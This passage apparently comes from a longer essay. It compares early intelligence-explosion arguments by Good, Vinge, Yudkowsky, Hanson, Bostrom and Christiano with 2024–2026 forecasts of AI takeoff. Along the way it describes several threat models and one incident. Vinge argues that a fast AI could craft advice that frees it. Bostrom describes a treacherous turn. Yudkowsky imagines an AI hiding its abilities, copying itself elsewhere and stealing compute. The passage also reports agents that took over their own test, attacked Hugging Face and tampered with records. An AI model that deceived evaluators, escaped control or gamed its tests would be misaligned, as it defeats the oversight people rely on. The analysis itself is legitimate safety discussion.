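Christiano also wants companies to slow down before they have a clearly dangerous model, because he doubts they could keep one secure. If a company built a superintelligence and then stopped to make it safe, a foreign government might steal it, and the company would be in a close race against people who were even less careful. Better security takes time to build, so he would probably slow down now, while a theft would do less damage.

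## What differs from intelligence-explosion stories before 2020

People have discussed an intelligence explosion since the 1950s, and earlier writers described much the same feedback loop as later ones. But the earlier writers had almost no data on AI itself, and they disagreed about whether the explosion would happen inside one machine or across the whole economy. Christiano wrote the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff eight years before the warnings he issued in November 2026.

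### Good and Vinge

Concern about AI's aims is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 lecture at IBM, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, after which machines would handle every problem in science and technology. He left open whether this would lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

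In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good gave a short argument for an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument doesn't justify that certainty, because each improvement might be smaller or harder to find than the one before. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the philosopher David Chalmers later pointed out that the argument needs a further assumption, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

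I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. When Yudkowsky quoted this passage, he stopped just before that condition.

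The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needed. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and most expected computers to match it in 10 to 40 years. Others suspected that single neurons did far more than people assumed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

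Vinge expected some warning signs, such as machines taking over more and more skilled jobs. But he thought the breakthrough itself might surprise even the researchers who caused it, perhaps while they were adjusting a few settings. He thought the human era could end a month or two later, or a day or two later.

Vinge's arguments about control are still in use. He argued that an AI thinking a million times as fast as its keepers would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and could work out helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. Developers could build rules into the AI, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour developers who left them out. He expected laws against advanced AI to fail for a similar reason, because they would only ensure that someone else built it first. Aschenbrenner's argument about China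 and the dilemma facing OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* both start from this problem.

### One machine or the whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky later summarised both positions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary of his side.

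According to that account, Hanson thought any one AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people. AI labour would start out expensive and do a small share of the world's thinking, then get cheaper and do more, so growth would speed up gradually and everywhere. This would still be fast by ordinary standards, since he predicted that the world economy would eventually double in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky replied that people had invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He argued that an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much faster than any in human history.

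Yudkowsky illustrated the disagreement with a nuclear reactor, though he warned that the comparison was not itself an argument. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He described three corresponding futures for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For instance, suppose 1,000 units of work improve an AI by 3 units, the logarithm of 1,000. If the AI puts those 3 units back into the work, the total improvement rises only to 3.001.
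- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. This was Hanson's view.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and the returns come quickly.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, Yudkowsky counted better software and access to more existing computers as quick returns, and new chip factories as slower ones. The current distinction between a software intelligence explosion and one that needs new hardware is very similar.

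Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from evolution and games. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving a brain does not get drastically harder at each step. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Computer chess gave some support for the opposite view, because programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, although chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than hardware. We can learn little from either case about a research team improving AI. Yudkowsky listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably couldn't know.

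He also argued that such an AI would be dangerous. In his view, a very intelligent system could have almost any aim, and developers could easily give it the wrong one because human values are too complicated to fit into a simple instruction such as "make people happy". Almost any aim would also give it reasons to acquire matter and energy and to stop anyone from changing its aims. An AI whose only aim was to make paperclips would therefore threaten people without hating them. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, summed this up as "indifference, not malice".

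Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each extra unit of ability. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows by a steady percentage, as in the later models when r is 1. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, growth keeps speeding up, as it does when r is above 1. This can happen even while good ideas get harder to find, because the effort needed for each doubling of ability can rise while the effort needed for each extra unit falls.

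Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong aims behaves well while it is weak, because people could still shut it down, and acts against them once they no longer can. If an AI might do this, good behaviour in tests would provide little reassurance that a more capable system was safe.

### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano proposed settling part of the argument by counting takeoff as slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even in a slow takeoff the economy would grow faster than the world economy has ever grown.

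He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a superhuman AI would have almost as large an effect. The world would therefore already be changing dramatically when the most powerful systems arrived. He reasoned likewise that an AI that improves itself slowly should come before one that does so quickly.

Economic history gives this some support. *Hyperbolic growth*, an earlier post by Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40, down to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975. No doubling in the list was more than three times as fast as the one before. A jump from more than 20 years per doubling, the recent pace, to less than one year would break the pattern. But the early figures are rough estimates,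 and nothing in that history could improve its own intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans, but no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had already argued that this was because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers deliberately make each system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design could produce a huge gain in general ability, and that developers might come across such a change.

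Yudkowsky also expected weaker AI to have little effect on the economy, however capable it was. AI might be able to drive, but it could not persuade officials to allow self-driving cars on the roads. In his view, people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was mostly bureaucratic. He therefore predicted that world output would stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles abruptly ended the world.

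One of Yudkowsky's illustrations closely resembles the later scenarios and includes many of the steps that *AI 2027* described month by month. In it, a company uses an AI to help build smaller systems, and the AI improves the next version of itself. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing power, and it becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities. It then secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy steals more computing power and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one of many possible paths.

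Christiano's test also has a weakness separate from Yudkowsky's objections. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until its own output was nearly as large as the rest of the economy's. Suppose everything except AI produces 100 units a year, while AI's output grows tenfold each year, from 0.125 units to 1.25, 12.5 and then 125. Total output rises from about 100 units to 101, 112.5 and 225. The economy doubles in the last year after growing by only 12 per cent over the previous two, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed.

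Tom Davidson avoided this problem in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He guessed that this step would require between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely around 10,000 times. Part of the increase would come from investors spending more as they saw what AI could do, and part from AI speeding up research. According to Astral Codex Ten, his best guess was that the step would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

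The report describes a takeoff that is gradual by the standards of the older debate but fast by almost any other. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The report's main assumption is that more computing power steadily produces more capable AI. According to the same article, it barely addresses Yudkowsky's worry that someone might invent a new kind of AI that makes calculations based on computing power irrelevant.

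### The stories compared

| Feature | Before 2020 | 2024–2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Machines design better machines | AI helps to build better AI | Inherited |
| What improves | Usually a machine's own design or code | A company's research output, and so its next models | Revised |
| Who does the work | One system, or the whole economy | Many copies of a few models inside a few companies | Revised |
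| What it needs | A new insight, or a computer as powerful as a brain | Chips, experiments, data and time for training | Revised |
| How fast | Hours to months, or several years on the gradual view | Months to a few years | Revised |
| Evidence | Evolution, chess, hardware trends and economic history | Benchmarks, time horizons and company records | New |
| Condition for acceleration | k above 1, with no measured value | r above 1, with rough estimates | Revised |
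| Dates | Periods of decades | Particular years, with smaller predictions along the way | Revised |
| Where wrong aims come from | People specify the wrong goal | Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Revised |
| Deception while weak | Predicted from theory | Also seen on a small scale | Inherited |
| Decisive advantage | For the first superintelligence or its owners | For whoever leads, human or AI | Inherited |
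| Warning for outsiders | Almost none, or years of upheaval | Some, but companies hold most of the evidence | Revised |
| Who gives the warnings | Mostly academics and independent writers | Also leaders and staff of AI companies | Largely new |

The most important change is that the newer argument starts with AI that is skilled at one job, AI research, whereas Good's started with a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. This makes the start easier to reach, since a system could set off the acceleration while it was still bad at other jobs, such as running a café. It also adds a step that Good did not need, from superhuman research to superhuman ability in general.

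The change from one machine to many copies is smaller than people often suppose. Yudkowsky's definition of self-improvement already allowed for populations of AIs that built better chip factories or earned money to rent more computers. But in his main scenario, a single system became far more capable than everyone else, while in current scenarios, a company's AI workforce outgrows its human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, the present pace of efficiency improvements would make that workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If all the copies share one model's faults, they would pose much the same danger as the single AI of the older stories.

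Ideas about what an explosion requires have changed more. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would take new insight and couldn't be solved by faster chips alone. If so, a small team might have succeeded without outsiders noticing. The AI of 2026 instead came from companies spending enormous sums on chips and data centres, which outsiders can see and count. Vinge came closer than most to expecting this, since he thought the software would take many false starts and a lot of experimentation on powerful hardware. Insight still mattered, but the most important new idea of the period, training models to reason, did not set off an explosion.

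The newer writers can also measure what they are arguing about, which is an advance. Good had no measurements of AI's ability to design machines, and Yudkowsky had to infer the returns to intelligence from fossils. METR can time AI on software tasks and examine a company's records. By 2026, AI systems had also started doing parts of research by themselves. Chan and colleagues mention one that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

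It is less clear that the condition for an explosion has become testable. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked for formal models of returns that past observations could rule out. The estimates of r partly meet that request, but they are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun, so people with full access to the data could still disagree about whether one was under way.

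Dated forecasts aren't new either. Good's ran to the end of 2000 and was wrong. Vinge based his largely on the trend in computer hardware, and it runs until 2030, so a superhuman AI in 2027 would prove him right too. He mentioned a critic's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for 30 years. The newer forecasts differ because they include many smaller predictions. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* after a year, which nobody could have done with Vinge's essay.

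The explanation of how AI gets the wrong aims has changed with the technology. Older writers mostly imagined programmers giving an AI an explicit goal that left something out. Language models made it easier than Yudkowsky expected to get a machine to understand a vague request. But a model that can describe human values does not necessarily act on them, so newer writers worry more about what training rewards. The idea that almost any aim would lead an AI to want resources and control has held up better. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took over their own test just to understand how it was scored.

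The same incident fits poorly with one version of the treacherous turn. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI able to hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would not act at all, because it would expect to get caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did act, tried to tamper with the record and got caught within days. So careless AIs may provide warnings that patient ones would not. But people find out only about the AIs that get caught, so such incidents can't rule out patient ones.

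The idea of a decisive advantage has changed little. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, defines it as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else, and argues that it depends on the speed of takeoff. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, whoever is ahead probably has it. Chan and colleagues make the same point about states, and add that rivals might threaten or attack a country to stop it from gaining such an advantage. Yudkowsky deliberately left politics out of his paper to ask how fast an AI could improve if nobody tried to stop it. In the newer stories, the outcome depends on what companies and governments do during the acceleration.

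### Who was right?

Progress up to November 2026 looked much more like the future that Christiano and Hanson described. The length of tasks AI could complete grew from seconds to days over seven years, with no sudden leap from useless to superhuman. Weak systems came first, and people paid tens of billions of dollars a year for them. Several companies stayed close to one another in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that even openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones.

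Part of Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario also happened in a different order from the one he described. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an AI first improves itself as far as it can with the computers available, and only then becomes clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. But by 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these structures well enough to start replacing other methods, as Yudkowsky acknowledged that year. It could do nothing else, and its success did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

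Yudkowsky could reply that he never ruled out gradual progress before a fast takeoff. In the 2021 exchange he "guaranteed" that people would be able to look back afterwards and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it, perhaps including GPT-3. He also allowed that large language models might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution had. This is a fair defence, but if his view is compatible with smooth progress right up to the end, nothing that happens before the end can count strongly in its favour.

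The economic evidence supports Yudkowsky more strongly. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before anyone built the most powerful kind. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, yet AI had hardly affected total output or employment. Yudkowsky had predicted that combination, and for roughly the right reasons. Hanson's picture also fits this evidence poorly, because research automation was concentrated in a handful of companies rather than spread evenly through the economy.

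The result of Christiano's test is not yet known, but the forecasts of November 2026 imply that his prediction would probably fail it. For a four-year doubling to finish by the end of 2030, world output would have to start growing by about 19 per cent a year almost immediately. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028 and soon doubled output within a year, takeoff would count as fast. His prediction could still pass if factories, power stations and regulators delayed growth in the physical economy for several years after superintelligence arrived. As the example of the AI sector shows, it could also fail even if he was right that AI itself would improve smoothly.

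Hanson and Yudkowsky originally disagreed about whether one system could pull away from the rest, and the answer depends on a stage that nobody has reached. In 2026, a four-month lead meant four months of progress at that year's pace, and competitors soon caught up. If research became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal more than three years of progress at the 2026 pace. Rivals could also use AI to speed up, and stolen or published methods might let them follow closely. But even if they were still only four months behind, they would trail by more in ability than any leading company did in 2026.
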